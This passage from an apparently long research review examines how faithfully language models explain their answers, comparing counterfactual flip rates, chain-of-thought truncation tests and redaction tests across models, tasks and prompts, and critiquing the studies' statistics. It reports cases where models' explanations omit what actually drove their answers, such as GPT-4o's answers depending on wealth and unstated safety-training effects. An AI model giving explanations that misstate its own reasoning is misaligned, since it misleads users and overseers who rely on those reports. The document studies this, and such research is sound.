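| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
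| What each man was doing | 0.37; 100% | 0.03; 100% | 0.03; 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04; 2% | 0.03; 0% | 0.03; 0% |
| How wealthy they were | 0.28; 2% | 0.64; 0% | 0.03; 10% |
| Faithfulness on this question | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o gave almost the same explanations, citing what the men in the question were doing and hardly ever mentioning their wealth. Their faithfulness scores differ because GPT-3.5's answers did depend on what the men were doing, while GPT-4o's depended on their wealth. Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and attributed this to the question's ambiguity. But when the experimenters removed the information about wealth, both often picked the man who asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues think that safety training had taught the models to hold back when a question mentions social identity,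 and the explanations left this out.

Over 30 questions from each of two datasets, the scores were as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

These results are weak evidence that more advanced models are less faithful, though they are often described as showing this. The intervals overlap so much that the order could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 came first on both datasets, but if the rankings were random, the same model would come first on both a third of the time. The comparison is also between older and newer models rather than smaller and larger ones, because the developers don't publish the models' sizes. A higher score isn't always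 preferable, either. GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety training, which Matton and colleagues consider potentially less harmful.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't need

The best-known evidence that larger models are less faithful comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which tested the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut this reasoning off partway, or inserted a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, they took this as a sign that the model had settled on the answer regardless of the reasoning. By this measure, larger and more capable models were less faithful on most tasks.

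A capable model can fail this test because it doesn't need to write out its reasoning. When asked for 24% of 30%, a small model may only get to 7.2% by writing out the multiplication, so its answer changes if the experimenter deletes that line. A larger model may get the answer without writing anything out, so it gives the same answer with or without the line. The multiplication could still be an accurate account of how the larger model got the answer, but it counts as unfaithful under this test.

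Lanham and colleagues' results for a single 175-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. On a set of algebra problems, the model answered 28% correctly without reasoning, and writing out its reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time. On easy school science questions, it answered 96% correctly without reasoning, and reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time. Across all eight tasks, the model's answers generally depended less on reasoning when it was more accurate without it. The accuracy gained from reasoning was a poorer predictor of this dependence. On a set of logic questions, reasoning improved accuracy by only about one point, yet the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except algebra.

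*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the size comparison with other model families and at first found a similar pattern, with less faithful reasoning above a certain level of capability. It offers much the same explanation, that larger models may already have the knowledge used in the reasoning stored in their weights, so what looks like unfaithfulness may reflect accuracy.

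The blanking tests of Madsen and colleagues could penalize a stronger model in the same way, because it may be able to classify a review from fewer words.

### A disagreement about models or about tests?

Lanham and colleagues measured whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. The studies that favour larger models measured whether an explanation names the things that the answer depended on, which can be true even of an explanation written after the answer. These findings don't really contradict each other, because a model could get better at naming what its answer depended on while scoring lower on causal faithfulness.

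Some of the remaining disagreement comes from which models the researchers compare. Siegel and colleagues compare sizes within a family, where the design and training are similar. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares 12 reasoning models from different developers and finds almost no relationship between size and faithfulness, with size accounting for only 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0% for faithfulness. An OLMo model with 7 billion parameters scored 56.9%, about the same as QwQ. The larger OLMo model did much better than the smaller one, though its training was also somewhat different. Size may well help when models are otherwise alike, but models from different developers usually differ in other ways too.

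The task probably matters too. Larger models have an advantage on common-sense questions, where a plausible explanation is usually a true one. In the bake-sale question, by contrast, the answer depends on something that a model's explanation tends to leave out. Mayne and colleagues also tried their method on questions from the social bias dataset. Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. Task differences don't explain the newer models' low scores on medical exams, but with only 30 questions, those scores may be due to chance.

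Siegel and colleagues found that larger models explained themselves more faithfully even within proprietary families, but Mayne and colleagues found no such improvement in proprietary families. The studies have no model in common, so the disagreement could come from the newer models or from the different test. Running both tests on the same families would help to settle this. For now, there is good reason to expect more faithful explanations from Qwen 3 14B than from Qwen 3 0.6B, but not to expect the same advantage for Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude Sonnet 4.5.

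## Why does the same model pass on one task and fail on another?

A model can have a flip rate above 90% on film reviews and below 20% on maths problems, even if its self-knowledge is equally good on both. The score is lower on tasks where far fewer edits would succeed, and on tasks that need an answer the model can't work out.

### Seven models on six tasks

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked seven open models for counterfactual self-explanations on six datasets:

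| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Possible answers | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Whether a one-sentence film review is positive or negative | 2 | 500 |
| Twitter financial news | Whether a tweet is bullish, bearish or neutral | 3 | 750 |
| MGNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 3 | 750 |
| DiscrimEval | Whether to decide in a person's favour, for example on medical treatment | 2 | 70 |
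| FolkTexts | Whether a person described in US census data earns more than $50,000 a year | 2 | 500 |
| GSM8K | The answer to a school maths problem | Any positive whole number | 250 |

For each item, they picked a target that differed from the model's answer. For a maths problem, the target was the model's answer plus a random number from 1 to 10. They then gave the model each revised input in a fresh session and counted a pass only if it answered with the target.

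These are the flip rates, in per cent, for a plain request at temperature 0:

| Model | SST2 | Twitter | MGNLI | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68 | 72 | 58 | 56 | 20 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 87 | 87 | 94 | 67 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 96 | 90 | 58 | 82 | 94 | 8 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 97 | 78 | 85 | 87 | 54 | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 84 | 80 | – | – | 9 |
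| Gemma 2 27B | 99 | 75 | 72 | 86 | 100 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 95 | 77 | 81 | 78 | 44 | 14 |

The dashes mark two datasets for which Gemma 2 9B returned no usable counterfactuals. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues record these as 0%, but failing to give an explanation is a different problem from giving a false one. Gemma returned a usable counterfactual for only 15% of the maths problems, so its 9% there is based on few items.

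Every model did worst on maths. The average flip rate was 92% on SST2 and 10% on GSM8K, a much larger gap than between any two models' overall averages. But the task alone doesn't determine the flip rate. On FolkTexts, it ranged from 20% to 100% among the models that returned counterfactuals.

The models' ranking also reverses between tasks. Mistral 7B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 27 points on FolkTexts but lost to it by 29 points on MGNLI, with margins of error of only two to four points.

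Mistral-Small scored 97% on film reviews and 13% on maths. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues suspect that models struggle with counterfactuals because they learn by predicting the next word, whereas people naturally think about how things could have been different. That may be true, but it can't explain the gap between the two scores because it applies equally to every task.

### Did the larger models do better?

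In the first version of the paper, a preprint from February 2025, the results table shows that larger models produced valid counterfactuals more often than smaller ones from the same family in 12 of 18 comparisons, less often in 5 and equally often in 1. But Dehghanighobadi and colleagues wrote that the smaller models tended to do better. They named MGNLI as an exception where the larger Gemma did better, although it scored 23% there and the smaller one 91%. They probably swapped "smaller" and "larger" by mistake.

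The September 2025 revision describes the trend as mixed. The larger model now wins 13 comparisons and loses 5, but this overstates its advantage. Two of the wins are comparisons in which Gemma 2 9B's output is missing, and others are by as little as one point. If we leave out those two and count only the gaps where the margins of error don't overlap, the larger model has seven wins and four losses. Llama accounts for six of the wins and none of the losses, Mistral for one win and two losses, and Gemma for the other two losses.

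Size seems to have helped in the Llama family and hardly at all in the others. Even for Llama, the larger model is also a later version, so the difference may have come from its training. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found no strong or consistent correlation between flip rates and either model size or rank on a public leaderboard.

Some scores changed a lot between the two versions. Gemma 2 27B's score on MGNLI rose from 23% to 72%. The scores of 0% for Mistral-Small on maths problems and 33% for Llama 3.1 8B on decisions about people come from the preprint, and the revised scores are 13% and 56%. The revision used a different selection of items and a higher numerical precision, but neither seems likely to move a score by 49 points. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also describe repeatedly refining their prompts and the scripts that extract the answers, which may have mattered more.

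### How much has to change

The sentiment of a short film review is easy to reverse. Replacing "dreadful" with "delightful" may be enough, and with only two possible answers, any change of answer produces the target one. But in successful SST2 counterfactuals, most of the sentence was new on average. The edit distance (the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, as a share of the longer text's length) averaged between 67% and 89%, depending on the model. As with Llama 2's rewrite of the Ned Kelly review, such a pass reveals little about the original answer.

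In MGNLI the answer depends on how two sentences relate. Take an invented pair:

> Three children are playing football in the park.
>
> Some children are outdoors.

The second sentence follows from the first. The model could make the two contradict each other by moving the game to a sports hall, or make the second sentence merely possible by deleting the mention of the park. Changing "football" to "chess" would do neither, although it alters the first sentence just as much. The model has to find the words that matter for the second sentence, and it needs a different edit for each relation between the two.

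The difficulty with FolkTexts is judging how large an edit is needed to change the model's own prediction. Any model can guess that a shop manager earns more than a cashier, but whether it predicts an income above $50,000 after promoting a 24-year-old cashier to manager depends on its own cut-off. Two models with the same general ideas about pay can have different cut-offs. If most of the people in the data lie close to a model's cut-off, modest edits will work, while another model may need to change the cashier's job to surgeon. This could account for some of the spread between 20% and 100%, although nobody seems to have tested it.

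Rewriting more of the text didn't reliably raise the flip rate. On FolkTexts, Mistral 7B had a flip rate of 94%, and its successful edits changed about a quarter of the description. Llama 3.1 8B's successful edits changed about two thirds, but its flip rate was 20%.

### Whether the model can do the sum

Maths problems add an obstacle of their own, because the model may be unable to calculate the answer to the problem it has just written. In an example from Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and eats them all. A 70B Llama model correctly answered 48 slices. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 50, it gave Albert a third small pizza and added two extra slices to one of the small ones. The correct answer to the revised problem is

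2 × 16 + 3 × 8 + 2 = 58

and the model, when re-tested, answered 54. The two extra slices alone would have brought the total to exactly 50.

The example also shows that the result depends on whether the counterfactual must produce an exact target. The model's answer changed from 48 to 54, so this counterfactual would have passed under the version of the flip rate that counts any change.

The standard request asked only for the final answer, so the models had to do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down, once to design a problem with the right answer and again to solve it. A model that designed the problem correctly 30% of the time and solved a correct one 40% of the time would pass on about 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the problems, which is close to the real scores. These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out cases where two mistakes cancel out. If the Llama model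 had twice miscounted Albert's slices as 50, it would have passed, because the test compares the model only with itself.

A hand check gives some support to this explanation. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues took 50 revised maths problems from each model and checked whether the correct answer really was the target. Models that wrote more correct problems tended to have higher flip rates (rank correlation 0.76), but with only seven models, this correlation is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05).

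The one model trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, scored 14%. The experimenters may have lowered its score by limiting every response to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), since such models often write far more than that before they answer. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and a current model would probably be much better at the arithmetic.

A low score on maths is still a failure for the user, because the model's explanation implied that it would answer 50 to the revised problem, and it didn't. But the solution might be to improve the model's arithmetic rather than its ability to describe its own behaviour.

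### When the test blanks words out

Word lists and redactions face different obstacles, because a pass requires the model to stop answering once the named words are gone.

A model that names words equally well on two tasks can still fail more often on the one where the evidence is repeated. If a review has four phrases, each enough for the model to call it negative, the test removes the evidence only if the model names all four. A model that names each phrase with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, will name all four in 0.8⁴ = 41% of cases. If a question asks where Mary is, and the model can answer only if it sees both "Mary" and "hallway", blanking either word is enough. For the same model, the test then removes the evidence in 1 − 0.2² = 96% of cases.

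Tests of this kind usually rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes to the answer independently. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this doesn't hold for language models. In the review with four phrases, the phrases together decide the answer, but deleting any one has no effect as long as another remains.

The model may also be able to answer without the text. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed, and that they answer questions whose inputs lack the necessary information. If a test removes all the praise from a positive review of *The Godfather* but leaves the title, a model that has learned the film's reputation may still answer "positive".

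Herrewijnen and colleagues say that such a result can count as evidence against the explanation, since the model didn't need the words it named to reach its answer. That is a reasonable reading, but the model may instead have relied on the praise while it was there and fallen back on the film's reputation only once the praise was removed. The re-test gives the same result either way. This problem doesn't arise with Mary and the hallway, because the model couldn't have learned from its training where this particular Mary is.

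Stored knowledge may cause problems for other tests too. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit (2025) studied whether explanations help people predict what a model will write for a related input. The explanations helped with summaries, but there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. Limpijankit suggests that this kind of test may suit skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

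### Willingness to say "unknown"

Even if the right words are gone and the model can't recover the answer, it still has to admit this. Some models would rather guess. Here is an invented case with two models that are equally good at naming the decisive words:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Names the decisive words | 80% | 80% |
| Answers "unknown" once they are gone | 90% | 30% |
| Faithfulness score | 72% | 24% |

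The score is the product of the first two rows, assuming that neither model ever answers "unknown" while the decisive words are still there. Model A looks three times as faithful as model B only because it abstains more readily. The two columns could also describe one model on two tasks, because a question obviously has no answer when a place name is blanked out, but a model can still guess the sentiment of a film review full of blanks.

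An experimenter could correct for this by removing the decisive words from some texts by hand and measuring how often each model abstains. Dividing each model's score by its abstention rate gives 72 / 90 = 80% for model A and 24 / 30 = 80% for model B. This correction would be harder on real texts, because somebody would first have to know which words were decisive.

Only word lists and redactions require abstention, so it can't explain the differences in flip rates.

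Madsen and colleagues keep only the items that the model classified correctly, and this filter may also matter more on some tasks than on others. Suppose a model can work out 20% of the items in a yes-or-no task and guesses the rest. It will get 20% + 40% = 60% right, so two thirds of the items kept are lucky guesses. A guess is hard to explain faithfully because it hardly depended on the text. On an easy task, the model understood nearly all of the items kept. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues don't filter their items this way.

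### Two ways to pass

A model may pass because it can predict its own behaviour. Madsen and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the classification and the explanation, so a model writing an explanation could, in principle, simulate how it would classify the edited text. Or it may be imitating people both when it classifies and when it explains, which wouldn't require any such prediction.

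Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that language models were poor at modelling themselves. The explanations tested in *Mind the Gap* largely agreed with human judgement but didn't fully follow the model's own decisions, which also suggests that these explanations imitated human ones.

Imitation should work well on film reviews, because people mostly agree on which words make a review negative, and a model trained on their writing will mostly agree with them. It should work less well on FolkTexts, where people have no common opinion about exactly which cashier earns more than $50,000, and the model has to predict its own cut-off. On maths problems, imitating how a competent person would describe the solution doesn't help if the model can't carry out the steps. To pass through self-knowledge, the model would have to predict its own mistakes.

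The high scores on SST2 and low scores on GSM8K therefore fit the idea that these models were mostly imitating people. They don't prove it, because a model that knew exactly how it classifies film reviews could still be bad at arithmetic. To distinguish imitation from self-knowledge, we need tasks on which the model behaves differently from people. GPT-4o did so in its answer about the bake sale, and its explanations left out the men's wealth. If a model correctly predicted its own unusual answers on such tasks, that would be much better evidence of self-knowledge than a 99% flip rate on film reviews.

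## Does changing the wording of the prompt change the score?

Rewording the request for an explanation hardly changed the score in three experiments that tried it, but asking for something different has sometimes changed it by tens of points. When researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how a house would have to differ for its price estimate to change, the model passed every time. When they asked for the smallest difference that would change the estimate, it passed 10% of the time. Other changes in what researchers asked for had almost no effect.

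### Two kinds of change

A paraphrase rewords an instruction without changing the requested procedure, for example by replacing "revise" with "modify". A procedural change alters the steps, the constraints or the information available to the model. One test is whether every response that satisfies one instruction would also satisfy the other. If the request is to revise a description of a cottage until the model classifies it as expensive, turning the cottage into a mansion is acceptable. It would not satisfy a request for the smallest such revision, so adding "smallest" is a procedural change. Asking the model to list the decisive words before editing a text is also a procedural change, even if the edit turns out the same, because the model writes the edit with that list in its context.

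If a paraphrase moves the score by 30 points, something is wrong with either the score or the model, because a user could just as easily have typed either wording. Both scores may be correct if a difference that large comes from a procedural change, because the two prompts then describe different tasks.

Madsen and colleagues' standard request told models to make as few edits as possible, while the plain request used by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues set no limit. A difference between the two studies' flip rates could therefore come from the procedure as well as the models.

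### Rewording the request

In their 2025 study of decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 20 versions of a plain request for a counterfactual and 20 of a request for the smallest edit. Each version of the plain request had to keep the list of permitted values, the order of the instructions and the point that the model's own answer should change, but could vary the verbs, the sentence structure and the layout of the list. When they tried all the versions on Llama 3.3 70B with the house-price task, the results varied only slightly between versions of the same request, and no version produced edits that were both successful and small.

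For the plain request, this isn't very surprising. Llama passed 100% of the time, typically by proposing a house far beyond its cut-off, and it could still do so under any wording that made clear the answer should change. The rewordings of the stricter request are better evidence. Only about one edit in ten succeeded, so a better wording could have raised the score a lot, but none of the 20 raised it much.

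A model's average score can stay the same across wordings while its results on individual items change. Suppose a model passes 80% of items under each of three wordings. If its failures are random and independent across wordings, it passes only about 51% of items (0.8³) under all three, so many of its passes depend on the wording.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether results for individual items depend on the wording of the question that the model answers, rather than the wording of the request for an explanation. They had o3 write 50 versions of a question about a person's income and ran Llama at a temperature of 1, which makes its answers more variable. The answers were stable except for people close to the model's cut-off. Of the edits that had originally failed to change the answer, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions, so for this model and task, few of the failures were due to the wording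 of the question in the re-test.

In their 2026 study of simulatability, Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt on Qwen 3 32B, using datasets on heart disease, income and breast cancer. For heart disease, the three versions gave the model the role of a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist.

| Role | NSG (95% interval) | Predictors' accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
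|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 27.4% (23.7 to 30.8) | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Professional | 29.9% (26.4 to 33.4) | 71.4% | 79.9% |
| Specialist | 26.3% (22.8 to 29.7) | 71.3% | 78.9% |

The intervals overlap widely. The professional role has the highest NSG, even though predictors were slightly less accurate with its explanations than with the generic role's. It scores higher than the generic role because predictors were less accurate without explanations in the professional role than in the generic one.

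The prompt versions mainly change the model's assigned role, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rewording the request for an explanation. A model playing a cardiologist might judge some patients differently from one playing an assistant. Because the model gives its answer and its explanation in response to the same prompt, the answers may have changed along with the explanations. The results make a large effect of the role unlikely, but they don't rule out a three-point effect, which would be enough to reorder many of the larger models that Mayne and colleagues compared.

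Madsen and colleagues had found similar stability with six wordings on Llama 2 70B. Each of these three experiments tested rewording on a single open model, and none of the models was small, so they can't show whether some models are more sensitive to phrasing than others.

### Asking for the smallest edit

The 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues also shows how much a single added constraint can matter. They tested seven models on the house-price task, on predicting a person's income from age and education, and on predicting heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each dataset contained every combination of the permitted values, such as all 1,600 combinations of floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers recorded each model's answer for every combination, so they could look up whether an edit changed the answer and find the smallest edit that would have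 changed it.

The plain request was to revise the data so that the model would have given the other answer. The stricter request was for the smallest revision that would do this, so that the new data would lie just across the model's "internal decision boundary". It also explained how to measure the size of a revision. For data with p features, the distance between the original z and the revision z′ is

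d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

where rangeₖ is the difference between the highest and lowest permitted values of feature k. Floor area runs from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so adding 500 square feet gives a distance of (500 / 9,500) / 4 = 0.013. The number of bedrooms runs from 1 to 5, so adding one gives (1 / 4) / 4 = 0.063, nearly five times as much.

These are the flip rates, in per cent, for the plain request followed by the stricter one:

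| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 → 50 | 100 → 15 | 100 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 89 → 11 | 92 → 13 | 94 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 93 → 10 | 78 → 21 | 91 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 100 → 18 | 100 → 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 19 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 32 |

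The score fell in all 21 cases under the stricter request, by 32 to 90 points. The gap between models can also widen. On income, Claude and Llama are practically tied under the plain request, but Claude leads by 52 points under the stricter one.

A model can meet the plain request with very little self-knowledge. Suppose it classifies a certain kind of house as expensive from 6,000 square feet upwards, and it is given one with 4,000. Any area between 6,000 and 10,000 will pass, so the model can safely choose the largest. Under the stricter request it has to find 6,000, and it fails if it predicts that 5,000 is enough.

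If a model's estimate of its own cut-off were rough but unbiased, its edits would overshoot about as often as they fell short, and it would pass about half the time. Most of the scores are well below half because the models' edits tended to be too small.

The models might have failed because they couldn't work with the definition of distance. Mayne and colleagues tested this by asking each model which of four alternatives was closest to a given house, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The two DeepSeek models and o3 got between 98% and 100% right, and the other four got between 58% and 72%. Trouble with the arithmetic may therefore explain some of the weaker four's failures, but o3 got a perfect score on this test and still failed on 60% of the houses. The choice of formula mattered little, as Llama's flip rate was 12% or 13% with three other measures of distance.

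Scores were lower under the stricter request, but models generally found the smallest successful edit more often. Averaged over all models and tasks, they found it 3% of the time under the plain request and 15% under the stricter one, although the rate fell for both DeepSeek models on income. On houses, o3 never found it under the plain request but did so 24% of the time under the stricter one. When o3's edits to houses succeeded, they overshot by an average of 42% of the greatest possible distance under the plain request and 1% under the stricter one.

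The stricter request also produced many more false explanations. A doctor might ask a model what would put a patient at low risk of heart disease. An answer that changes the patient's age, blood pressure and cholesterol all at once is true of the model but not much help. If the answer is instead that slightly lower blood pressure would be enough, and it wouldn't be, the doctor is misled about how the model classifies patients. Without re-testing the model, the doctor can't tell this answer from one of the few that locate the cut-off correctly.

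### Naming the decisive words first

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared their plain request with a longer procedure. The model first had to list the words, phrases or sentences that led to its answer, then alter them as little as possible so that its answer would become the target. The flip rates below, from the February 2025 preprint, are in per cent, with the plain request first. They cover six of the seven models and five of the six tasks, at temperature 0. The September revision changed some of the scores for the plain request.

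| Model | DiscrimEval | FolkTexts | SST2 | MGNLI | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 → 30 | 6 → 26 | 42 → 24 | 61 → 33 | 4 → 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 → 47 | 67 → 69 | 94 → 83 | 87 → 91 | 13 → 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 → 84 | 68 → 58 | 84 → 95 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 2 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 84 → 60 | 53 → 37 | 98 → 83 | 84 → 72 | 0 → 74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 → 46 | 100 → 46 | 99 → 86 | 23 → 72 | 6 → 5 |
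| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 84 → 70 | 34 → 29 | 92 → 76 | 72 → 56 | 3 → 4 |

Across all seven models and six tasks, the score fell in 30 comparisons and rose in 11. (It was 0% both times for Gemma 2 9B on FolkTexts.)

The two largest gains are probably errors. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues single out Mistral-Small on maths problems as a case where the longer procedure helped, and give its new score at temperature 0 as 72% in the text and 74% in the table. But at temperature 0.5, the score rose only from 0.4% to 1%. The same table gives scores for re-tests with the earlier conversation still in view. Every other model scores higher on maths with the conversation than without it, and so does Mistral-Small at temperature 0.5, with 67% against 1%. At temperature 0, however, Mistral-Small is listed at 1% with the conversation and 74% without it. Most likely, somebody swapped the two scores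 at temperature 0, and naming the decisive words did almost nothing for Mistral-Small's score on maths problems.

Gemma 2 27B's gain on MGNLI also disappears at the higher temperature, where its score fell from 73% to 70%. The revision gives 72% for the plain request at temperature 0, so the 23% figure looks like the mistake.

The large drops are more consistent across temperatures. At the higher temperature, Llama 3.3 70B's score on DiscrimEval again fell by almost half, from 96% to 49%, and Gemma 2 27B's score on FolkTexts fell from 100% to 45%. DiscrimEval has only 70 items, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points, but the drop is much larger than that.

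It isn't clear which part of the procedure lowered the scores. The model had to write a list, restrict its edits to the items on the list and keep the changes small. The last requirement resembles the one that lowered every score in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, and Llama's successful edits on DiscrimEval did shrink, from an average of 30% of the text to 11%. The goal also differed for film reviews and tweets, where the plain request asked for a change in the sentiment of the text and the longer procedure asked for a change in the model's answer. The researchers would have had to add the requirements one at a time to separate their effects.

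On MGNLI, the successful edits of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B became much larger under the longer procedure. Mistral's grew from 29% of the text to 78%. But the procedure's effect on the flip rate depended strongly on the model. Mistral's flip rate rose by 28 points and Llama's fell by 28, with similar results at the higher temperature. As a result, Llama's flip rate was 3 points higher than Mistral's with the shorter prompt but 53 points lower with the longer one.

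### New steps that made little difference

Changing the procedure doesn't always change the score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B writes out its reasoning before answering, and Mayne and colleagues read 30 of these texts from the house-price task with the stricter request. The model never tried to predict its own answer to the revised house. It reasoned about what generally makes houses expensive, as if the cut-off were not its own.

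The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan. It had to propose a revision, imagine seeing the new data in a fresh session and predict its answer. If it predicted a changed answer, it had to try a smaller revision, and otherwise a larger one. After considering at least five candidates, it had to choose the smallest one that it expected to work. The model followed the plan, but its flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its successful edits overshot slightly more than before. The plan helped little because it relied on the model's predictions about itself, which were often wrong.

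Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, test two other prompts and conclude more generally that faithfulness is "a model property, not a prompt property". They study chains of thought, not explanations written after the answer. They remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time and ask for the answer again. Step necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. A low share may simply mean that the model can answer without the reasoning, as in Lanham and colleagues' experiments.

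Basu and Chakraborty tested two alternative prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with 100 film reviews. The first asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. Step necessity was 15.4% with this prompt, compared with 14.1% with the standard prompt. The second asked the model to break down the main signs of sentiment one by one, and step necessity was 20.6%, compared with 11.9% with the standard prompt. Basu and Chakraborty count a result as robust if it changes by no more than 5 points, so the second result was not robust by their standard.

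Basu and Chakraborty argue that the model's reasoning hardly mattered and that neither prompt changed this. That seems fair, because OpenAI's o4-mini scored 88% on the same task. But one model and two prompts can't support a general claim about where faithfulness comes from. They also report large differences between tasks. Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra had a step necessity of 6% on film reviews and 89% on maths problems, so even if faithfulness is a property of the model, it varies by task.

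The two effects are also hard to interpret. The standard prompt's scores in the two comparisons differ by 2.2 points, so a change of 1.3 points could easily be noise. The first prompt also made the reasoning longer, increasing the average from 12.3 steps to 17.6. Multiplying the number of steps by the share that were necessary gives about 2.7 necessary steps, up from 1.7. The model may have written more necessary steps along with many more unnecessary ones.

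The second prompt lowered accuracy from 95% to 76%. It may have made the model less certain of its answers, and removing almost any sentence can change an uncertain answer. If so, the higher score would reflect less stable answers, not more faithful reasoning.

### What a steady score can hide

Two prompts can get the same score with very different explanations, because the flip rate doesn't measure whether an edit keeps the original sentences. Llama 2 70B edited the Ned Kelly review twice, both times with instructions to make as few edits as possible, but only one of the two versions kept the original sentences.

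Explanations can be more informative even when the score is lower. With the longer procedure of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, Gemma 2 27B's flip rate on film reviews fell from 99% to 86%, but its successful edits changed 30% of the text on average, down from 72%. Someone who wanted to know which words mattered might well prefer the smaller edits, even though more of the attempts failed.

A new prompt may also change the score by changing which replies the researchers can use. Mistral 7B's flip rate on film reviews rose from 84% to 95% with the longer procedure, but the share of reviews for which it returned a usable counterfactual fell from 85% to 70%. The flip rate covers only the usable counterfactuals. Across all the reviews, the model's success rate fell from 0.85 × 0.84 = 71% with the plain request to 0.70 × 0.95 = 67% with the longer procedure.

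Unreadable replies may also explain an odd result from Basu and Chakraborty. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 classified 79% of film reviews correctly when it reasoned step by step. When Basu and Chakraborty told it to answer with a single word, it scored 3% in one test and 0% in another, even after they spelled out the required format. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score of 0% suggests that the scoring script often found no answer, perhaps because the reply ended too early. Basu and Chakraborty instead conclude that the model can't do the task without reasoning.

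Dehghanighobadi and colleagues suggest tailoring prompts to each model, and Mayne and colleagues, in their 2026 study, suggest an automated search for better prompts. The opposite effects on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B suggest that different models would need different prompts. A search that rewarded only a high flip rate would choose the plain request about house prices, even though o3 responds to it by proposing mansions, so the search would have to reward small edits too. The researchers would also have to test the winning prompt on new items, because the best score among many prompts is always partly due to luck.

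## How large are the effects of size, family, task and prompt beside one another?

In a single study that varied all four, model size had by far the largest effect. Family and task mattered mostly in combination, and the prompt mattered least on average. But among models with at least 7 billion parameters, the prompt changed the scores on film reviews about as much as the choice of model did.

Kalyvas and colleagues tested four Llama 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model did two tasks with three versions of the prompt asking for a counterfactual. The results cover all 60 combinations, so the effects can be compared directly.

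### Two tasks and three requests

Both tasks come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection in which people have marked the passages that support the correct answer. One task is to judge the sentiment of film reviews, which average 774 tokens. The other, e-SNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and its texts average 16 tokens. Kalyvas and colleagues allowed only "yes" and "no" as answers.

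The three conditions differ in how the model produces its edit:

- **Baseline:** a new session tells the model how "the classifier" labelled the text and asks for a minimal edit that would reverse the label.
- **History kept:** the model writes the edit in the conversation where it gave its original answer.
- **Words first:** the model lists the words that caused the label, then changes as few of them as possible and nothing else.

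The baseline request does not identify the classifier as the model itself. When the conversation history is kept, the model can see its own answer and the exact question that the re-test will repeat. The model has this history only while it writes the edit, unlike in the earlier experiments that kept the conversation in context during the re-test.

These are the flip rates in per cent:

| Model | Reviews: baseline | History kept | Words first | e-SNLI: baseline | History kept | Words first |
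|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 10.8 |
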